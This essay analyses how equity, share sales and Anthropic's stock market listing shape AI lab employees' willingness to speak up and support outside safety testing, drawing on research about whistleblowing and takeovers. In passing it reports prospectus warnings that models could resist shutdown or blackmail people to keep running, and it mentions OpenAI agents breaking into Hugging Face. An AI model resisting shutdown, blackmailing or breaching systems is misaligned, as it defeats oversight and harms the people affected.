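Someone who resigns still loses their unvested equity, whether they leave quietly or as a critic. An employee with $4 million left to vest has a strong reason to stay, and perhaps to avoid a public quarrel that could get them fired. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked at their labs for years, and Axios presumed that their stock had vested. Some of them may have delayed resigning until it did.

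Employees also have reasons to stay silent that aren't in their equity agreements. Several current OpenAI employees anonymously endorsed the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which called for whistleblower protections. They feared retaliation even though the company had already withdrawn its threats to vested equity. They could still lose their jobs, and a researcher who wants to work at another lab may worry about what its managers will think.

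Confidentiality agreements add to this caution, although people disagree about how much. In the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's case, one commenter who had signed OpenAI's agreements at least three times thought they were reasonable and left people free to discuss anything they had learned elsewhere. Another had met many people who found the legal boundaries so unclear that they shared almost nothing. A company that wants its staff to speak to outsiders could state in writing which subjects they may discuss.

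Locked-up equity does not silence everyone. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company and still held vested OpenAI equity that he couldn't sell. He argued openly that AI labs capture only a fraction of the value their models create, a claim unlikely to raise the value of his own shares. But he was discussing the industry's economics, so he had less reason to expect retaliation than someone accusing former managers of ignoring a danger.

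## How have share sales and stock market listings changed employees' stakes since 2024?

OpenAI's threats against departing staff in 2024 had force because employees had few chances to sell their shares. Since then, OpenAI has held three large share sales, and Anthropic has held two and then listed on the stock market. Employees with savings can more easily risk a dispute with the company. But the shares that employees have kept are now worth far more, and so is the stock they have yet to earn.

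### Private sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported the terms of OpenAI employees' share sale to SoftBank at the end of 2024. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) puts that sale at $1.5 billion and describes two larger ones since. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) repeats The Information's dates for Anthropic's two sales, but the press has not reported how much Anthropic's staff sold in either.

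| Sale | Amount | Valuation | Buyer | Sellers | Cap per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | About 400 eligible | $10 million (former staff were sure of only $2 million) |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank | More than 600 | $30 million, reached by about 75 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | Not reported | Not reported |
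| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not reported | $61.5 billion | Anthropic itself | Not reported | $2 million, and at most 20 percent of holdings |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Not reported | $350 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI's October 2025 share sale made many people rich at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that OpenAI had raised the cap per seller from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request. The roughly 75 people who reached the new cap received about $2.25 billion between them, a third of the total. If there were 600 sellers, the other 525 averaged about $8.3 million each before tax, enough for most people never to need another job.

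But even if every seller still worked at OpenAI, only about 15 percent of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 got cash from the sale. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so nobody who joined after the November 2023 letter could take part.

The cap also affected junior and senior people differently. A researcher with $30 million of eligible shares could sell all of them and then judge an outside test without thinking about the share price. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said in court that his shares are worth roughly $30 billion, so the same cap let him sell about 0.1 percent of them. The people with the most say over whether to accept outside testing therefore still stood to lose nearly as much as before if testing lowered the share price.

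Employees who sold early have also missed large gains. Stock sold for $1 million at OpenAI's $157 billion valuation would have been worth about $5.4 million by August 2026 if the share price had risen in line with the company's value. The true figure is somewhat lower because OpenAI issued new shares in between. Staff who saw colleagues miss these gains have a reason to sell as little as they can.

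Wilson presents these sales as a way to keep staff, who grow frustrated when they are wealthy on paper but can't yet sell their stock and may owe tax on it. One broker of private shares called tender offers "just a release valve for liquidity". An employee who has just received $8 million may therefore be content to stay and no more inclined to complain than before.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

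Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, that price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised as well as those it has issued. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale.

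The share price then swung from $115.10 on the first day to below $83 on 24 November and $73.85 the day after, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reported that it had recovered to close at $121.04 by 3 December. Press figures for the company's total value in these weeks are hard to compare because they count different numbers of shares, so the share price is the better guide to what employees gained and lost.

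NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each. Most employees probably hold much less, since early staff received their options when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that, according to the prospectus, directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day. If that was a tenth of their holdings, they held about 3.2 billion shares, worth some $262 billion at the listing price, which is roughly in line with NPR's estimate.

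A lock-up is a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell their shares. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* gives the main lock-up terms at Anthropic as 180 days for most shareholders and 365 for the co-founders. Staff can sell sooner, in the steps of 10 and 35 percent described earlier, with the second step in early 2027. The founders can sell up to 29 percent of their holdings after about six months. They can sell the rest after a year or once the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first.

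After the early 2027 sale, most Anthropic employees can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around each quarter's results. Many must then wait 60 days for the first sale, twice the legal minimum. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior executives, because executives know things that could move the share price. According to Mint, an adviser to Anthropic employees thinks the rule lets managers share sensitive information with the whole staff, since nobody can rush to sell on it.

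### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic is unusually frank about the dangers of AI in its IPO prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models could resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep running. The company also told investors that it might develop models too quickly to evaluate them and make them safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI systems acting on their own with unintended results.

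As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

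The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical of the filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow the development of its models only if the whole industry does. This independent scrutiny costs shareholders little, but slowing down alone would cost them a great deal, which may be why the filing does not promise it.

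After publishing its prospectus, Anthropic added text on AI safety in an amended version of 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The SEC reviews a company's filings before it lists and can ask it to substantiate claims or say more about risks. Companies often revise their filings in response, but also for reasons of their own (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026), so the new text may or may not have been a response to the SEC.

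### Employees' votes and the trust

The prospectus also gives Anthropic's staff a formal part in its oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are disinterested, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. According to NPR, the trust can be dissolved only if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of shareholders with voting rights vote for it. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, for example, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and cancel the trust's control.

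In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to remove directors who had no shares. Anthropic's employees could do something similar by voting to abolish the trust, but all seven founders would have to agree, so a single founder who wanted the extra tests could protect it. Tallarita was describing a possibility, and nobody has reported an attempt.

Ordinary shareholders have almost no such influence. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the Los Angeles Times concludes that the public will have no voice in running the company. Outside investors who dislike a costly safety decision can therefore do little except sell, but selling lowers the share price and with it the wealth of the founders and employees. Tallarita expects investors to pressure Anthropic in this way when its safety decisions hurt profits.

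### OpenAI's postponed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed draft papers for a listing it planned for that year. It now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) on 1 December. Until it lists, its employees have to rely on private sales.

Reporters have given different reasons for the delay in OpenAI's IPO. In September Sam Altman described the time as an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, linked the longer wait to worries about safety. Those worries cannot be the whole explanation, because in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Dina (2026) had already reported in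 *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman might hold out for a higher valuation.

Money has since become a more pressing concern for OpenAI. Exame reports that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping in September to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that revenue was below the company's own targets.

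OpenAI's staff are therefore again waiting for a large payout that bad news could delay or shrink, as they were in November 2023. A damaging outside report on a new model would cost them more in spring 2027 than a year later, because by then many of them could have sold their shares.

### More freedom and more to lose

Suppose an Anthropic employee had 100,000 vested shares when the company listed, worth $8.3 million at $83 each. She sold 10,000 on the first day at the opening price of $111.50 and received $1.115 million before tax, which left her with several years' salary in the bank. At the closing price on 3 December, her remaining 90,000 shares were worth about $10.9 million, more than her entire holding had been worth at $83.

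A test that lowered the share price by 5 percent would have cost this employee about $415,000 before the listing and would cost her about $545,000 now, so she has more financial reason to avoid one. But losing her job would no longer put her home or her children's education at risk, and she could pay a lawyer. Cash makes it much easier for an employee to take a personal risk such as resigning or testifying to a regulator. It does less to make her want a test that could lower the value of shares she still owns.

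The listing also removes one of the threats that OpenAI once used, exclusion from tender offers. Anthropic's lock-up terms put current and former employees in the same group, and once the lock-up ends, a lab cannot stop a critic from selling shares on the stock market. This protects former employees more than current ones, who still depend on managers for promotion and new grants.

Unvested stock still gives employees a financial reason to stay, and that reason grows as the share price rises. In the earlier example of a recruit who received 10,000 options in late 2024, the unvested half was worth $408,500 at the listing price and about $599,000 at the price on 3 December. If she resigned in protest over safety that day, she would give up about $190,000 more than she would have two weeks earlier, solely because the share price had risen.

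The timing of sales also affects employees' incentives. Thousands of Anthropic employees will be able to sell 35 percent of their shares from the same day in early 2027, two trading days after the annual results. The employee with 90,000 shares could then sell 35,000 of them, and a 5 percent fall just before that day would cost her about $212,000 if she sold them all. Nearly everyone in the company has the same reason to hope that no bad news arrives in the weeks before. The shares that staff must hold for longer work against this incentive.

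The compulsory trading plans add only a little to that incentive. In the earlier example, an employee who could sell everything within a month would lose from any test whose delay cost more than 0.04 percent of the company's valuation. A 60-day wait raises that threshold to about 0.08 percent. The plans do stop an employee who learns of a failed test from selling before the public hears about it, unless the sale was already scheduled.

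A public share price also lets staff see within minutes, instead of at the next funding round, how much a safety decision seems to have cost them. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist quoted by Futurism, thinks slowing the release of models will become much harder once index funds and retirees own the shares. But Anthropic's price fell by 36 percent between its first-day high and its low six days later. An employee who had seen that might hardly notice a 5 percent drop caused by a delayed model, and couldn't be sure of the cause.

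### What securities law adds

A listed company must report its finances every quarter, and investors can sue it if it misleads them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to punish employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, whether to a federal agency or to their own supervisor. An Anthropic evaluator now has this protection if she tells her manager that the company has misdescribed a safety test to investors. The act does not protect leaks to journalists, according to a 2011 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California.

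Like the SEC's rules on employment contracts, this law helps little when a company has told investors the truth. Anthropic has warned investors that it may not have time to evaluate new models properly, so an engineer who objected to a hurried release would find it hard to argue that the company had deceived its shareholders, and would have to rely on California's 2026 act, if it covered that job. Fuller warnings may therefore leave less room for a complaint under securities law.

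The same appeals court has also ruled, however, that a company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it knows it already has. An employee who knows of an undisclosed loss of control over a model could have a strong case. That employee might also hesitate longer before speaking to an outside researcher, because such news could move the share price and managers will have warned staff not to pass it on.

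Listing also makes senior insiders' share sales public. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* reports, citing an SEC filing, that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on 27 November. The page garbles another insider's trade, so its figures may be unreliable. Only directors, top executives and very large shareholders have to disclose their trades, so outsiders still can't tell whether a researcher who judges a model's safety was about to sell.

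### Tension inside Anthropic

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published nine days after the listing, reported that Anthropic was struggling at times to keep its safety-conscious culture. Its sources were three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

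An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the idea that the company had changed, telling Nolan that it had remained true to its vision and wanted to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab could also succeed commercially. At the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure".

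Nolan's article is reasonable evidence that some insiders are uneasy, but weak evidence that shares are the cause. Five people are a small sample of more than 5,000, and former employees are more likely than current ones to be critical. Rapid growth would dilute the founding culture even if nobody owned stock. Many of the critics in the article are outsiders who object to what Anthropic is building. One of them, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company does not speak for the AI safety community.

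Equity could still worsen the effect of growth. The early employees, who were the most likely to join for safety, also have the cheapest options and can soon afford to leave. If many do, most of the remaining staff will have joined later and have more of their stock still to earn. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that sudden wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Nobody has yet published figures on who has left since the listing.

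### Pledges to give the money away

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, Futurism reports. Donors who make such a pledge may still have a financial motive to resist scrutiny, even though they won't keep most of the money, because a lower share price would leave less money for the causes they support.

An employee with $8 million in shares might plan to give away the same 80 percent. If an outside test lowers the share price by 5 percent, she loses $80,000 of what she meant to keep, and her charities lose $320,000. If she thinks the charities would do more good with the money than she would, the loss may trouble her more than it would trouble a colleague who planned to spend everything. She may even feel a duty to resist the test, to protect money for malaria nets or AI safety research.

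If the employee gives the shares away now and the charity sells them, the test costs her only $80,000 and costs the charity nothing. If she keeps the shares and promises to give them later, she has the same interest in the price as before, and a pledge is easier to revise than a completed gift. The lock-up prevents many Anthropic shareholders from transferring most of their shares at once, so for now most of them can only pledge.

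Charities, like employees, can come to depend on a lab's success. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) says that 5 percent of Anthropic's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". That would be about $75 billion at the valuation Mint gave. Kahawatungu is a minor outlet, and its article doesn't explain who will run the fund or whether the fund may sell its shares. Those details would determine how closely its grants depend on Anthropic's success.

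Money from lab shares may also come to pay for scrutiny of the labs. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. One of the two listings has yet to happen. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth.

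That dependence creates only a weak incentive to suppress any single investigation. For example, an evaluator that received $36 million a year from Berger's projected $40 billion might publish a report that cut the labs' valuations by 5 percent. If giving fell in proportion and every recipient took the same cut, the evaluator would lose $1.8 million a year, and few organisations would bury a serious finding to avoid that loss.

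The evaluator could lose all $36 million if it displeased a grant-maker. Donors who worked at a lab may have friends there and may sincerely believe that a harsh report is unfair. Even without threats, an evaluator can guess which findings would make the next grant less likely. Such funding is still probably better than the usual arrangement, in which the lab chooses the testers and sets their terms. An evaluator could protect itself further by taking several years of funding upfront, in cash, from donors with no ties to the lab it is examining.

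## What happens in other industries when employees hold company stock?

Employees in other industries have owned company stock for decades, so economists can measure effects that are still hard to see at AI labs. They have mostly studied whether employees expose wrongdoing and whether employees side with managers against outsiders who want control of the company. These choices differ from asking for an outside test of a model, but they affect the employee's own wealth.

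### Who exposes corporate fraud

Shareholders almost never expose corporate fraud, according to Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*. If owning shares made people watch a company's managers closely, shareholders would expose fraud often. The researchers collected 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and searched roughly 800 news articles on each to work out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

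Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13 percent, auditors about 10 percent, the SEC 7 percent and shareholders 3 percent. Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, as do researchers who run a lab's safety tests.

Dyck and colleagues also checked whether stock made employees more likely to expose fraud. They grouped together people with a financial interest in the company's success, such as shareholders and the analysts and auditors who work for them, and found the group no more likely than others to expose fraud. Adding employees of companies in the top quarter for average option holdings, above $6,699, did not change the result. This counts against the idea that equity makes employees more likely to report fraud, but it doesn't show that equity kept anyone quiet.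 The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, which is where any silencing effect of stock would have been strongest.

### Stock options and silence

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether stock options keep employees silent about financial misreporting. Companies that misreport their finances usually overstate their results, which raises the share price and benefits employees with options while the price stays high. Managers who are misleading investors therefore have a reason to give ordinary staff more options. The study compared 663 companies whose shareholders had sued them over misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with companies that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016).

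Posner (2016) gives the averages in a summary of the study on a law firm's blog. The accused companies granted ordinary employees options over 2.49 percent of the company's shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62 percent at the other companies. But the accused companies had been granting 2.17 percent before the misreporting began, so almost two thirds of the gap predates it. Only the rise from 2.17 to 2.49 percent, which Fortune (2017) put at 14 percent, could be payment for silence. Grants fell to 1.67 percent after the violations became public.

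The comparison among the accused companies is more striking. Where an employee blew the whistle, the company had granted options over 1.37 percent of its shares during the misreporting. Where nobody did, it had granted 2.44 percent, or 78 percent more. (These averages must come from a slightly different sample, since both are below 2.49.)

The pattern is consistent with options buying silence, but it has other possible causes. Young, fast-growing companies tend to grant a lot of options, and they may have fewer long-serving employees who know the accounts well enough to spot a problem. Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is "circumstantial", because they cannot observe why any employee stayed quiet. Sloan (2016) agreed in a published discussion of the study and called the evidence puzzling in several respects.

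Employees' holdings may be too small to discourage them from exposing fraud. At three quarters of the companies that Dyck and colleagues examined, the average employee held less than $6,699 in options. Even if exposing a fraud made those options worthless, the loss would be small compared with the risk of never working in the industry again. Finance staff, who are best placed to notice misreporting, may have held far more than the average. If a few thousand dollars does discourage people, it is probably because they feel part of the company's success rather than because they calculate the loss.

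Newly granted options are also an odd way to pay for silence. Their exercise price is normally the share price on the grant date, which the fraud has already inflated, so they pay off only if the price rises further. They become worthless if the fraud comes to light some other way. An employee who expects the fraud to collapse within a year should value them at almost nothing.

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 participants. The effect of stock options on willingness to report a fraud depended on when the options vested and whether they were in profit. Participants whose options were about to vest were more willing to report if the options were in profit, while those whose options would vest much later were more willing if the options were out of profit. The researchers suggest that people about to receive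 profitable options want to stop the damage to their value, while people with unprofitable options that vest much later have little at stake and can act on principle.

In the same experiment, half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud if they had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading. So some of those who seemed most willing to report may have planned to sell first. The paper is a draft under revision, and what people say they would do in an experiment may differ from what they would do at work.

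A recent Anthropic recruit mostly holds options that are deep in profit but years from vesting. That combination was associated with less willingness to report. In another experiment, cited by Scheetz and colleagues, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that people with freely sellable stock were less willing to report than people with restricted stock. This fits the earlier payoff model, in which an employee who can sell next month has the most reason to avoid bad news.

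### Rewards and retaliation

Financial rewards for whistleblowers have a clearer effect than stock. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their staff are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries.

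The researchers tested several other explanations. Rewards might attract baseless accusations, but a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries. Employees might speak up more in regulated industries generally, or in companies with fewer layers of management, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for both. The main weakness is the small sample, since the percentages imply that only about 20 of the 152 cases came from health care.

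*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It examines appeals court decisions that made whistleblowing under the act more rewarding. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If larger rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

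In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82 percent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own name said that the company had fired them, forced them out or greatly changed their job as a result. Many of the others hid their identity, though the paper gives the share as 45 percent in one place and 37 percent in another. Three whistleblowers whose reward cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting between five and ten years. Most of the employees had no prospect of such a reward.

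Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether fear of losing a job keeps employees quiet by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income people lose if they are fired. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and it found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints seem to have been about real problems. The effect appeared mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

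This is better evidence of cause and effect than the options study, because a company does not choose how much unemployment benefit its former staff receive. It also supports the earlier point that cash makes it easier for lab employees to take personal risks. But workers who report a dangerous machine are also protecting themselves, while an AI researcher who reports a dangerous model is mostly protecting strangers. The recruit in the earlier example would also forfeit about $599,000 in unvested stock by leaving Anthropic in December 2026, far more than unemployment benefits would replace.

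Legal protection can help, but its effect depends on enforcement. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, although their data covers only about the first two years. California's 2026 protections for AI staff may also do little unless the penalties are large enough to matter to companies valued at around a trillion dollars.

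Employees may also doubt that a complaint will lead to anything. Heese and Leonelli (2025) explain in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that many don't know regulators have whistleblower programmes, or are unsure whether regulators will investigate a tip. In the United States, a dedicated regulator inspects workplaces for safety and issues fines, but an engineer who wants outsiders to test an AI model before its release may not find any official with the power to order a test.

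### Employee shareholders as managers' allies

Research on takeovers is closer to what happened at OpenAI in November 2023 because it concerns staff who help managers keep their jobs. In a hostile takeover, a buyer tries to gain control of a company by buying its shares against the managers' wishes. *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) presents a mathematical model of why employees might help stop one.

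Suppose stricter management would save a company $100 million in wages. The chief executive owns 2 percent of the shares, so they would gain $2 million. Avoiding conflict with the staff is worth $5 million to them, so they leave wages alone. A buyer who owned most of the company would keep most of the saving and would cut wages. The staff therefore prefer the current chief executive, who can offer them generous pay because other shareholders bear nearly all the cost.

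Now suppose the staff own 15 percent of the shares, and the buyer cannot gain control without them. After a takeover the staff would lose $100 million in wages, but their shares would rise by $15 million. They would sell only if the buyer paid them an extra $85 million to make up the difference. Other shareholders would hold out for the full value of their shares after the takeover, so the buyer could profit only on shares it already owned. If it owned 10 percent:

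buyer's net gain = wage saving × (share the buyer already owns − share the staff don't own)

= $100 million × (10% − 85%) = −$75 million

The buyer would not bid. In this model, staff shares always discourage a takeover if the buyer needs them, because the share the buyer already owns is always smaller than the share the staff don't own.

American managers used employee share plans to defend against hostile takeovers. A Delaware law from the late 1980s made a hostile buyer wait three years to complete a takeover unless it obtained 85 percent of the shares or met certain other conditions. An employee share plan with 15 percent could therefore block a quick takeover. The camera company Polaroid was the first to use the tactic, against the investment firm Shamrock Holdings, and others copied it.

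Pagano and Volpin cite several studies in support of the model. Chaplinsky and Niehaus (1994) and Beatty (1995) found that employee share plans made takeover attempts less likely. Rauh (2003) estimated that each extra 1 percent of a company owned by employees reduced the chance of a takeover by up to two percentage points. He also found that after a state passed a law against takeovers, employee ownership fell at companies registered there relative to others. This suggests that some managers had wanted employee shareholders partly as protection against takeovers, and needed them less once the law provided it.

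*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions*, by Masulis, Wang and Xie, examines what managers do with that protection. In 3,778 acquisitions by large American companies between 1996 and 2009, investors reacted worse to the announcement when employees owned at least 5 percent of the acquiring company. Companies that made bad acquisitions were also less likely to face a takeover bid in the next three years if employees owned that much.

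Masulis and colleagues found that the link between employee ownership and bad acquisitions was strongest at companies that paid unusually high wages, treated staff well or had more union members. Employees who own shares lose money when their managers overpay for another company, but they seem to tolerate the loss if they get enough in return. The study doesn't show that employee ownership caused the bad acquisitions, and it measures harm to shareholders, not to the public.

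Employee ownership can also have good effects. Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that plans holding less than 5 percent of the shares benefited both employees and shareholders at companies with a moderate number of staff. Larger plans brought smaller benefits on average, partly because companies often set them up to save cash or to win allies against a takeover. NPR estimates that employees hold about 15 percent of Anthropic, well above that threshold. But Anthropic's founders already control the company's votes, so they don't need staff shares to prevent a hostile takeover.

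In Pagano and Volpin's model, employees use the votes their shares give them to oppose a takeover and protect their wages, even though the takeover would raise the value of those shares. So the takeover research does not show that owning shares makes employees loyal to managers, and employees can take the managers' side without owning any. When the steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch tried to buy its rival Thyssen in 1997, Thyssen's managers warned that thousands of jobs were at risk, and unions, politicians and the media joined the protest. Krupp withdrew its bid. At OpenAI, by contrast, employees had no votes that could stop the board, so they threatened to resign, and the value of their shares was one of the things they stood to lose.

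Takeover studies suggest that staff will defend managers who treat them well against outsiders who might replace those managers. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive is that kind of outsider, but a government institute that tests a model for two weeks can't cut anyone's pay or appoint a new boss. The studies therefore give more reason to expect employees to resist strong board oversight than outside testing.

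### Why auditors may not own shares

Financial auditors also judge companies whose share price may depend on what they find, and US regulators deal with this by banning ownership. Under the SEC's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is not independent if the firm, a member of the audit team or that person's spouse or dependants own any shares, bonds or options in the company it audits. The ban also covers senior colleagues who could influence the audit and the other partners in the lead partner's office. It applies whether or not the holding affected the auditor's judgement.

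Auditors still want to keep their clients despite the ban. Dyck and colleagues found that half the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within the year or soon afterwards, compared with 14 to 15 percent of those who audited a fraudulent company without exposing the fraud. The auditors who exposed fraud did not gain significantly more new clients than those who didn't.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the consulting work that audit firms could do and moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors. A new auditing standard that year also gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud. The share of exposed frauds that auditors detected rose from 6 percent to 24 percent. The reforms came in the same year, just after the Enron scandal, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients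 existed before and after, so it cannot explain the rise. A similar ban for people who test AI models would remove one conflict of interest, but testers would also need protection from losing their contracts when they report a problem.

A ban on ownership would also be harder for AI testers to follow than for accountants, who can sell shares in a listed company in minutes. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for an outside testing organisation may be unable to sell vested equity until the next tender offer. Testing organisations could keep such researchers off work on their former employer, but they would then have to test that lab without some of the people who know it best.

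### Judging risk and reporting fraud

The whistleblowing studies are about fraud, which the law defines and punishes. An employee who finds false accounts knows that the company has broken the law, while one who thinks a lab should wait for an outside test is making a judgment about acceptable risk, and a reasonable colleague may disagree. Whistleblower rewards come from money the government recovers, so no one would get a reward for reporting a lab that legally released an untested model.

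Dyck and colleagues found that a company's share price fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A similar fall would cost an employee with $8 million in shares $1.6 million. Leaving aside the risk to their career, the employee would break even if exposing the fraud gave them a 3.5 percent chance of the average reward, $46.7 million. If the same employee instead asked for an outside test that lowered the share price by 5 percent, they would lose $400,000 with no chance of a reward.

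Lab employees' stakes are also much larger. OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025 was $1.5 million, more than 200 times the $6,699 that counted as a large holding in the fraud study. At ordinary companies, the loss on shares was probably trivial compared with the risk of losing a career, but at a lab it can exceed many years' salary. If small holdings discouraged whistleblowers at all, lab equity should discourage them more, though not necessarily 200 times as much.

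Whistleblowing also differs from signing a letter, because one person with the right documents can expose a fraud and bring down the share price. The stock option studies therefore apply best to the few people at a lab who can stop a release, and much less to employees who sign a petition with hundreds of others.

Outside monitoring seems to weaken the bad effects of employee stock. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more to make their profits look better, more through business decisions such as cutting useful spending than through accounting choices. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. The study covers profits, not safety, but if AI labs behave similarly, equity will distort decisions most at the labs with the least outside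 scrutiny, where employees would most need to press for it.

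## Have employees who hold equity pressed for outside scrutiny?

Lab employees with equity have publicly pressed for more oversight since 2024, mainly through three open letters and a series of statements in September 2026, but they have rarely asked for outsiders to examine their own employer's models. The letters attracted 13, about 120 and more than 1,100 signatures, and the one with the most signatures contained no demands on any lab. Nearly all current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold equity, so most signatories who worked there had money at stake, but outsiders can't tell how much.

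### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eight had already left. The five current employees were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and four people at OpenAI who signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

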